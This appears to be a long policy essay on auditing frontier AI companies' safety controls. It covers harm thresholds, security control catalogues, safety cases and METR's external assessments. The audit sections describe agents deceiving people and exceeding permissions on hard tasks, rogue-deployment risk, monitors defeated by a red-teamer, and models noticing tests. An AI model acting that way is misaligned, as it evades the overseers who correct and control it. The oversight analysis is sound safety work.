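The cyber estimate starts from the world's annual losses to cybercrime without AI. An earlier study put these at about $500 billion, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues use their own judgement to divide this total among ten pathways, from phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. They then estimate what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

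The paper estimates the added harm at $67.9 billion a year and compares it with the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose, because the law counts damage from a single incident, while the estimate covers a year of mostly small crimes. Dividing one figure by the other also gives a pass mark for safeguards. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of what it would be with public access. An auditor could at least try to check that figure, unlike a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

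The total depends little on advanced hacking. On the same assumptions, a model that could not complete a complex attack would still add $49.9 billion a year through simpler crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Much weaker models than Mythos Preview would therefore have exceeded a limit of $1 billion.

Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI does nothing to help defenders. They argue that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion even if defenders cancelled out all the simpler crimes, because about $18 billion would remain. Nearly all of that $18 billion depends on the assumption that 60 percent of AI-assisted attacks on large companies succeed. A second estimate in the same paper, built up from the stages of an attack, puts the success rate at 8.4 percent. At that rate, the remaining harm falls to about $2.8 billion, or $0.6 billion if total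 cybercrime is at the bottom of its range. The harm would therefore probably still exceed $1 billion, but this is less certain than it first appears.

The proposed floor avoids this problem by using a simulated company network instead of the dollar figures. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, and a model reaches the floor if it ever completes the attack within 100 million *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The token limit has to be fixed because models get further when they can use more tokens, with no sign yet of levelling off.

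No model finished the attack before 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps and failed in all 15 attempts. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced the safeguards its framework required. A shared minimum standard would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which did better on the test but was subject to no cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy.

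The rule needs some changes before anyone adopts it. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that finishes the attack 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of meeting the requirement in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. They say testers should set the number of attempts beforehand but don't suggest one.

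The floor test also probably no longer distinguishes between the leading models, since OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks by September 2026. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for finding and exploiting real software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets, but they don't set pass marks for these levels.

### Too little evidence in biology

The formula for biological weapons is the same, but it measures harm in casualties. An attack needs several stages to succeed in turn, from planning to delivery, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

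Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack properly, a 2 percent chance of completing the laboratory work and a 10 percent chance of delivering the result. The overall chance of success is 0.1 percent. An AI model that made the planning certain to succeed would double that to 0.2 percent. A model that instead raised the laboratory stage from 2 to 20 percent would increase the overall chance tenfold, to 1 percent. Help with the hardest stages can therefore add much more risk, but most existing tests measure help with information and planning.

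Only Anthropic has run trials that come close to covering the whole process. In them, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well on their written protocols as people without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just short of the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. A model may also perform worse if it detects that it is being tested.

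Experts can estimate the missing numbers, but nobody can check their estimates against events, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is practically no record of them. Police and insurers, by contrast, see cyberattacks every day. Anterola and colleagues can therefore only describe what a floor would look like. It would apply if a model doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least a tenth of simulations, with the gains concentrated in the hardest stages. There are not yet expert estimates for those stages in a form that all the companies accept.

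### A speed test for automated research

Automated AI research has no past cases either, and it could lead to harm through too many pathways to list. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure how fast AI is improving.

The proposed floor is progress at five times the previous trend for at least three months, based on thresholds the companies already have. A year at Anthropic's doubled pace yields one extra year of progress. If the "several months" in OpenAI's Critical threshold means three, a company at five times the 2024 pace makes 15 months of progress in that time, which is also a gain of one year. Google DeepMind's wording, progress "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit.

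The two thresholds match only in the total amount of extra progress, so a company that passed Anthropic's could keep up the same pace for years without ever reaching the floor. The floor is therefore the least that all three companies have accepted, and it may well be too high to give a useful warning.

Progress has to be measured in some unit, and Anterola and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They try it on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index:

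- Mythos Preview scored 161. Opus 4.5 had scored 145, and came out 134 days earlier. The 16-point gain is equivalent to 43.6 points a year.
- Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two earlier models, Anthropic had gained 16.4 points a year.
- The ratio is about 2.7, well below 5.

An outsider can repeat this calculation in a minute. But the calculation can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, because a company might have bought more computing power. A company could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release. And a high score reflects research that is already complete, while the new model is only starting to speed up the next round.

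In November 2026, Anthropic declared its own threshold met based on expected progress rather than past results. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covered a single model while the declaration concerned where the research is heading.

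The proposed floor would almost certainly not have registered anything. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

Waiting for a factor of five would mean acting very late, so Anthropic's use of forecasts is sensible, but outsiders can't check it. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't include the names of the future models, or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them and when. Anthropic could partly fix this by publishing a predicted score and a date, so that others could later see whether its judgement was sound.

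### What auditors managed without a formula

Accountants might think it unnecessary to agree on measurements first, because they standardised the auditing of controls without agreeing on a formula for the risk of fraud. Under AS5, an auditor judges whether there is a "reasonable possibility" of a material error. The furniture wholesaler's clerk can match invoices to delivery receipts without anyone estimating how many false sales to expect each year.

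AI companies have also sometimes taken precautions against biological risks without waiting for a validated measure, which still doesn't exist. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its lower biological threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence.

Agreeing on measurements could also take a long time. It may never be possible to check estimates of biological risk against real attacks. In AI research, the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Requiring measurement first could leave the industry with no shared minimum controls at all.

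The comparison with auditing supports this objection less than it seems to, because auditors measured the size of a fraud in money even though they had no formula for its likelihood. The wholesaler's auditor could therefore decide that depreciation errors of up to $60,000 a year were too small to matter. Corrected accounts also showed, sometimes years later, where controls had failed. AI developers have no agreed unit for the harm a model might do and only a short record of failures. Without a common measure, a catalogue could require the same costly safeguards for every model, much as AS2 led auditors to test nearly everything. Alternatively, each company could decide that its own models were not dangerous enough to need them.

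That reply is convincing for safeguards that are expensive and depend on what a model can do, such as a halt to training or monitoring that adds a fifth to computing costs. But it is a poor reason to delay basic security. A register of copies and a second signature on exports cost little compared with the theft of a frontier model, whichever estimate of the harm is right. Even for the expensive safeguards, a rough test may be enough to start with. The paper's most usable result, the cyber floor, depends only on whether a model can finish a simulated attack.

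Better measurements also depend on having controls to measure. To replace their guesses about exposure, Anterola and colleagues need to know how often vetting lets in the wrong customers, how often users get around filters, and how well companies protect their weights. They expect most of these figures to come from independent audits of safeguards already running.

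## Whether the catalogue should be a detailed list or a set of principles

Companies that agree to start with basic security still have to decide how specific their shared text should be. It could require Birch to keep a register of every copy of its weights, or just to protect them. Accounting had both, in COSO's broad principles and AS2's detailed procedures.

Computer security is a better guide, because it has had control catalogues since the 1990s. They have given organisations a minimum to aim for, but many have complied on paper and were still breached. For AI, that record favours a short compulsory list for protecting model weights, and a different method for risks that nobody yet knows how to control.

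### The British list

In 1993 the UK's Department of Trade and Industry, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and seven large companies wrote a code of practice for information security (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme*, 2016). BSI's *Information Security* (2002) names Shell, Marks and Spencer and Midland Bank among the companies. TechTarget's *David Lacey* credits the original text to Lacey, who had managed security at Shell. So most of the drafters were businesses that would use the controls themselves, whereas an audit firm drafted COSO's framework.

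The code became British Standard BS 7799 in 1995. It described about 127 controls in ten categories and gave each one a control objective. It also marked some as "key controls", such as virus protection and security training. Users and academics objected, and the next revision dropped the label so that each organisation would choose controls to suit its own risks.

The British first proposed the code as an international standard in 1996 and narrowly lost the vote. A revised version passed a fast-track ballot in 2000 and became ISO/IEC 17799. According to SC Media's *ISO 17799*, critics complained that the fast track left little chance to resolve conflicts with existing standards, and that the text lacked technical depth. NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002) also said the standard contained too little information to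 support a thorough security review or a certificate. A catalogue with more than a hundred entries can therefore still be too vague to test.

BSI had already published a second part, in 1998, that organisations could be certified against. It requires a management system, in which the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects those that don't. This part became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, and the list of controls is now ISO/IEC 27002.

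A company can get the certificate without using every control on the list, but it has to justify each one it leaves out. DShield's *Tip of the Day*, a note for security staff, observed that this makes the list "somewhat mandatory". Even a flexible list can produce overcompliance, because a nervous manager may find it easier to adopt a pointless control than to justify its absence to an auditor.

### The American catalogue

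NIST published its own catalogue, SP 800-53, in 2005. Ross, Katzke and colleagues (2006) revised it the following year and wanted US federal agencies to choose controls in a more consistent and comparable way. NIST (2013) says it has worked on the catalogue with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Committee on National Security Systems since 2009. The government therefore wrote the catalogue mainly for its own use, though private firms have used it too.

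The two catalogues have moved in opposite directions. The table's later figures come from ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, Route Fifty's *'Substantial' changes ahead for federal cybersecurity controls* (2013) and FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*. NIST's current total includes "enhancements", which strengthen basic controls.

| Catalogue | Edition | Controls |
|---|---|---|
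| British, later ISO/IEC | 1995 | About 127 |
| | 2013 | 114 |
| | 2022 | 93 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Before the 2013 revision | More than 600 |
| | May 2026 | 1,014 |

The international list went from 114 controls to 93 in 2022, but the editors apparently removed nothing outright. They merged 56 controls into 24, kept the other 58 separate and added 11 new ones. People who maintain a catalogue have little reason to delete an entry, because someone may blame them if an attacker later exploits the gap.

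NIST makes its much longer catalogue manageable with *baselines*, which are ready-made selections of controls. An agency rates each computer system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm a breach could do, and starts from the matching baseline. heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022), a blog post based on NIST's data, counted 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate one and 370 in the high one, which is still little more than a third of the catalogue.

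NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* calls the baselines a "starting point". The agency then *tailors* its selection by removing controls that don't apply, substituting others where it has to, and filling in the blanks that controls leave. For example, one control limits how many times someone can enter a wrong password, but the agency usually sets the number.

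In 2020 NIST moved the baselines into a separate document. NIST's *The Next Generation Security and Privacy Controls* explains that different groups could then write their own baselines from the same catalogue. The revision also reworded the controls as outcomes, without specifying whether a person or a machine had to achieve them.

AI companies could usefully copy this separation. Suppose a shared catalogue had 200 entries, and Alder applied 60 of them to a model while Birch applied the same 60 and 30 more. The companies would still disagree about how dangerous the model was, but a reader could see which 30 controls were in dispute. The companies could therefore agree on what each control means before they agree on thresholds. Baselines don't remove the need for thresholds, though, because somebody still has to decide which models count as high impact.

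### Compliance on paper

For years US agencies relied mainly on documents to prove that they had applied NIST's controls. The State Department spent about $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of security paperwork, or $1,400 a page, and much of it was soon out of date. The department then began scanning the computers themselves every few days and grading each office on the faults the scans found. By its own measure, risk on its main unclassified network fell by almost 90 percent in a year. The measure covered only faults that a scanner could detect, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

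The payment-card industry has a detailed private standard, PCI DSS, which card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. Heartland, a payment processor, had passed its assessment before hackers stole the details of more than 100 million cards in 2008. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking some 40 million card numbers.

Defenders of the standard cite Verizon, which investigates such breaches and reported in 2015 that it had never found a victim that was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This could mean that the standard works when companies follow it all year. But the standard has hundreds of requirements, so an investigator who already knows about a breach can nearly always find a requirement the company missed. Verizon's finding is weak evidence for the standard unless investigators look just as hard at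 companies that weren't breached.

Long lists also make it hard to know where to start. In 2008 a group of US officials and security specialists began picking out the controls that would stop the attacks they were seeing. They settled on 20, which developed into the CIS Controls, named after the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The first is to know what equipment you have. The British had given up on key controls a decade earlier, but the American group could base its choice on a good record of attacks. AI developers have a much shorter record, so they would have to base a priority list partly on guesswork. Even the CIS list did not stay very short. By 2021 it had 18 controls divided into 153 safeguards, 56 of them recommended for every organisation.

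Evidence that certified organisations suffer fewer breaches is thin. The British government says that organisations with the controls from Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. But careful organisations are more likely to join such a scheme, so the controls may not account for the whole difference.

Corey Angst and colleagues provided more useful evidence in 2017 from over 5,000 US hospitals. Having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology helped more where hospitals had made it part of their ordinary work, and even there the benefit took time. The study did not test certificates, but it fits the experience with PCI DSS in showing that an organisation can buy everything on a list and gain little from it.

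### A strict certificate that few wanted

How strictly auditors check compliance with a list may matter as much as what is on it. In April 1998 the British government launched c:cure, a demanding certificate for BS 7799. Certification firms normally needed official approval, but their individual auditors did not. Under c:cure, each auditor also had to pass a personal assessment. The DTI put £1 million into the project and expected the stricter certificate to become the preferred one.

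Its former head of security policy recalled a target of 20 to 30 certificates in the first year and 60 in the second. By July 2000 there were ten, and the scheme's committee closed it that October. Silva and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had been involved and found several causes:

- Companies could buy a cheaper certificate against the same standard, and many did not understand why there were two.
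- The assessments created a shortage of auditors. One candidate said an interviewer from another field of auditing could not understand why he refused to name his clients.
- Foreign supporters of the standard disliked a certificate that belonged to one country.
- Some companies saw no need for any certificate. A bank's security chief said the bank wrote the standard into its contracts and kept the right to audit its partners.

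BSI's position was also awkward, since it managed the strict scheme while selling the cheaper certificate.

Silva and colleagues suspect that c:cure would have spread if the government had made it compulsory. That seems likely, though companies might then have pressed for easier assessments. SAFA could face the same problem if it certifies auditors. If another body offered an easier certificate against the same list, developers would have good reason to choose it unless customers or regulators could tell the two apart.

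### Four ways to handle the laptops

An AI standard could take the form of a list, a management process, a set of principles or a safety case.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main management-process standard for AI. It is structured like ISO/IEC 27001, with an annex of controls to choose from. It covers how an organisation manages all its AI work, including risk. Anthropic has been certified since January 2025, so any developer that wants a process standard can already use this one.

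Principles are broader than a detailed list. The OECD's computer security guidelines, which governments revised in 2002, are an example. Pinsent Masons' *New security guidelines for e-commerce* quotes a British minister's hope that the guidelines would help create "a culture of security". One principle was to review and reassess security practices, which is good advice, but almost any company could claim to follow it.

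A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required one from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The operator states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The regulator then checks the argument for weaknesses.

The table applies each approach to the risk that one of Birch's researchers takes an encrypted laptop copy of the weights to a rival.

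| Approach | What Birch must do | What a reviewer checks | How Birch could pass and still lose the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Register every copy, encrypt it, and have two people approve each export | The register, the encryption and the approvals | The list omits laptops |
| Management process | Assess the risk, put someone in charge of it, choose controls and review them | Whether Birch followed its process | Managers record the laptop risk and accept it |
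| Principles | Protect the weights in proportion to the harm a theft could cause | Whether Birch's approach seems reasonable | The reviewer finds encryption reasonable |
| Safety case | Argue that no employee acting alone can remove a usable copy | Each step of the argument and its evidence | Nobody notices a false assumption |

The encryption protects Birch against a stranger who steals a laptop on a train, but not against the researcher who owns the laptop and knows the password. A list written to stop outside thieves could miss this problem completely, while a one-line ban on portable copies would solve it.

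A safety case would require Birch to address the problem more directly. Suppose the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, and each employee can send 5 gigabytes a day out of the network without review. One person would need 200 days to send a full copy. If staff inspect the transfer records every week, a thief could send at most 35 gigabytes, or 3.5 percent of the weights, before somebody had a chance to notice. That part of the argument is fairly strong. But Birch also has to show that the weights can leave only through the network, and someone could copy all 1,000 gigabytes to a laptop and take it out of the building in one evening.

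Safety cases can turn into box-ticking too. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that already believes its model is safe could easily make the same mistake, and its reviewers would need enough expertise to notice.

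Birch's case would also take months to write and review, whereas an inspector could check a ban on portable copies in days. The list is more efficient for preventing the theft of weights, because people already know many useful precautions. A safety case makes more sense for a model that might deceive the people who monitor it. No list of controls is yet known to be enough against that danger, so a list would give false comfort. In a safety case, the company would at least have to explain why it expects its monitoring to work, and critics could challenge the explanation.

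Anthropic's move from lists of controls to arguments about risk was therefore reasonable for the dangers it understands least, but less reasonable for the security of its model weights.

### Combining the frameworks with older standards

The companies would not have to write everything from scratch. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led paper, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards, including general ones such as ISO 31000 and one for medical devices.

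They would keep several things from the companies' frameworks that the older standards rarely contain:

- thresholds that lead to a definite decision, such as Meta's choice between stopping development, withholding a model and releasing it
- early-warning signs that trigger deeper testing
- channels for reporting serious incidents
- testing by outsiders
- safeguards designed for AI, such as filters against misuse and release in stages.

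They would take from the standards the reasoning that the frameworks often leave out. A company should define what it means by risk, justify its thresholds, and explain what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. It should look systematically for new dangers instead of starting from a fixed set. It should check how well its existing controls work and assess the risk that remains after it has added more. It should also give enough resources to the people responsible, which most of the frameworks covered vaguely or not at all.

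One of the standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51, ranks safety measures in order of preference: inherently safe design, then protective devices, then information for users. For Birch, keeping weights off laptops would come first, encryption second, and a memo reminding researchers to be careful last. This one-line ranking would probably improve Birch's security more than many pages of principles.

The standards also have serious limits. They tend to be abstract, most assume a product with a particular use, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Ziosi and colleagues compared documents and did not measure whether either kind of text had prevented any harm. Several of them, including Ziosi, had worked on codes or frameworks of their own, which gave them a stake in the subject. Their recommendations are sensible, and following all of them would improve the process, but it would not settle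 which controls Birch needs.

A workable catalogue would probably combine a short list with safety cases. The list would cover measures that are cheap, well understood and easy to test, including the register of copies, the second signature and the ban on portable copies. A company could replace any of them if it showed that another measure met the same objective, as the European code already allows for security. Birch, for example, could ask to keep its laptops, but it would have to explain how encryption stops a researcher who knows the password. For dangers without proven controls, the company would write a safety case, and measures that worked could move onto the list later.

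## Whether outside auditors can tell if the controls work

Before a measure can move from a safety case onto the list, someone has to show that it works. Outside specialists can already do this for some safeguards. They have tested the monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI and found faults. But there are no agreed criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the specialists depend on the companies for access and for permission to publish much of their evidence.

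### Three questions about one monitor

Suppose Birch uses thousands of AI agents for its own engineering work. A second model, the monitor, reads what each agent does and alerts staff when something looks wrong. Birch requires someone to review every alert within 24 hours.

An auditor can start by checking whether Birch followed this procedure. The auditor picks 60 alerts from the past year and finds that each has a review signed within 24 hours, so Birch passes this check.

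It is harder to find out whether the safeguard works. Testers stage 50 harmless imitations of dangerous behaviour, such as an agent copying a dummy file it has no permission to touch. The monitor raises an alert for 30 of them and misses 20. Staff review every alert they receive, but they receive none for those 20. An auditor who inspected only the reviews could report that the control was "operating as intended", which is all the White House accord clearly calls for.

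The hardest question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If Birch's agents attempted something seriously harmful ten times a year, a monitor that caught 60 percent of attempts would miss four. With only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent, so the monitor might instead miss three or five. Whether four is too many depends on how much damage each could do and what other barriers Birch has, and the companies have not yet agreed how to measure that damage.

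The estimate also covers only the kinds of behaviour the testers thought to imitate. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

An ordinary audit firm could answer the question about procedure. Testing the monitor requires people who understand AI agents and have access to the live system, and judging the remaining risk requires agreed criteria. Readers will trust the answers only if the auditor is also independent and free to publish them.

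### Access and skill

METR has come closest to doing this job. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let it use the company's most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning those models write out as they work. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed each company's use of AI as a whole, so it did not have to wait for a model release.

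The pilot examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises:

- **Means:** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, along with what the companies told it. Where progress was cheap to check, agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
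- **Motive:** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months, so even a sound assessment of this kind goes out of date quickly.

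Part of the evidence came from a direct test in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and defeated some of the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought the models of the time would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's working notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. In October 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with the safety group Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities. An auditor checking signatures on reviews would probably have missed all of these faults.

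Access has improved since the pilot. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Deep access makes the auditor a target too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Banning laptop copies of the weights at Birch would achieve little if its auditor kept a copy on a laptop, so the auditor should probably do the most sensitive work on Birch's premises.

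There may also be too few people who can do this work. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks. At that rate, one team could study one question at fewer than five companies a year. Six companies have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December. Most will probably need ordinary audit or consulting firms, which can start by checking procedures but would have to recruit specialists to test safeguards.

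### Judging without agreed criteria

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, so outsiders should act more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing enough evidence for others to disagree with them.

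METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports support part of this argument. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used its model Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because it was supported by METR's own later tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

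Financial auditors see similar results, since a company's accounts can be correct even when the controls behind them are poor. If METR had published only its view of the risk, readers would not have learned that Anthropic's argument for that view was inadequate.

The next report raised a problem with the threshold itself. Anthropic's policy treats an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from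 Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's public wording was defensible. But it was also the most reassuring way to describe an uncertain number, and readers learned about the uncertainty only because an outsider had seen both versions.

Cotra's objection is much weaker for the security of model weights, because an auditor can check Birch's register of copies without a settled science of AI risk.

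### What auditors may publish

METR's agreements have given companies different powers over what METR publishes. The October review in the table is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| Work, all 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, May | Internal models and private data | Redact its own private information, or leave without anyone announcing it | METR found no redaction important to its conclusions, except where the report says so |
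| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Redact anything or veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact private information, though METR could say that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the greatest formal power in October but did not use it, perhaps because METR had seen little that was secret. The November assessment went much deeper, and far more of its evidence was withheld. Better access will likely worsen this conflict, because an auditor who sees more will want to publish more material that the company would rather keep private.

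Because a company could leave the pilot silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth one started and dropped out. METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. It was reluctant to contest redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell from the report which company had the weakest monitoring.

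In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it included models from other companies, so the public evidence leaves considerable doubt.

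The evidence that METR found most persuasive is largely missing from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

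Anthropic's reason is good, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help rivals do the same. But the same reason would justify withholding almost anything commercially valuable, and Anthropic decided where to apply it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for allowing the investigation but suggested that Congress should read the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

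Secrecy is normal in company auditing too. Investors read the auditor's opinion but never see the working papers. They can accept this partly because the auditor follows a public standard and partly because PCAOB inspectors may examine those papers. METR's readers have neither assurance. Until they have both, Cotra's demand for published evidence is a sensible second best, even if companies will never fully meet it.

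### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit department avoids some of the secrecy problem because its staff already work inside the company's security perimeter. It checks controls throughout the year and reports to the board, not to the managers who run those controls. The accord requires an internal team with a similar job, but most companies scored zero on internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' study, so several developers may have very little to build on.

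*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed design, which divides audits into three levels. Audits of the model test what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Audits of the surrounding systems cover areas such as access to the weights, monitoring and incident response. Audits of governance check who may approve a release and whether the board gets the facts.

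Governance audits are the cheapest type, and their findings stay valid longest because reporting lines change less often than models do. But they can miss the main problem. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but hackers exploited known software flaws that it had not fixed. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it requires scarce specialists and its results go out of date fastest.

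Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit might cover only one release in three. They suggest yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent ones for the riskiest areas or after an incident. A quick review of something unexpected would take six to eight weeks, which is still slow because a developer may change its safeguards several times in that period.

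They favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The company's own auditors could keep the most sensitive material to themselves, while the specialists tested safeguards or checked the reasoning. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, worked partly like this. It relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the secret evidence directly. METR conceded that its methods would not have held up against a company trying to game the review.

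At Birch, internal auditors could repeat the 50 staged tests every month. The external auditor could redo a few and rely on the internal results for the rest, as AS5 allows. But Birch would have to keep people from auditing a monitor they had recently helped build, which is difficult when so few people understand it. The paper's design is based on other industries, so the paper offers no evidence yet that internal audit has prevented harm at an AI company.

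### Pressure on the people who test

An external auditor under the accord will depend financially on the company it audits. If Birch pays its auditor $5 million a year, a harsh report could cost the auditor that income, while a lenient one will cost it nothing unless something goes wrong and people blame the audit. An auditor that also sells consulting to Birch could lose that income too.

Sarbanes-Oxley reduced this conflict by having a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, hire the auditor. The accord's timetable makes that difficult, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the target date for their board committees to meet. Unless a suitable committee already exists, managers will probably choose the auditor.

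METR avoids the payment problem by relying mainly on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies for its tests. Its remaining weakness is that it depends on companies for access, and a company can manage without METR more easily than METR can study a company that has shut it out.

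Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

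Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company needs to stop employees from carelessly sharing secrets, even with an auditor. But whichever account is right, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less. Before an audit begins, the company and the auditor should agree in writing who may discuss what, and the company should promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

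Government testers can face pressure from higher up in government. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This arrangement is not evidence that anyone changed a test result, but the White House has an interest in the results because it negotiated the accord and wants American companies to win the AI race.

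### Who should check the auditors

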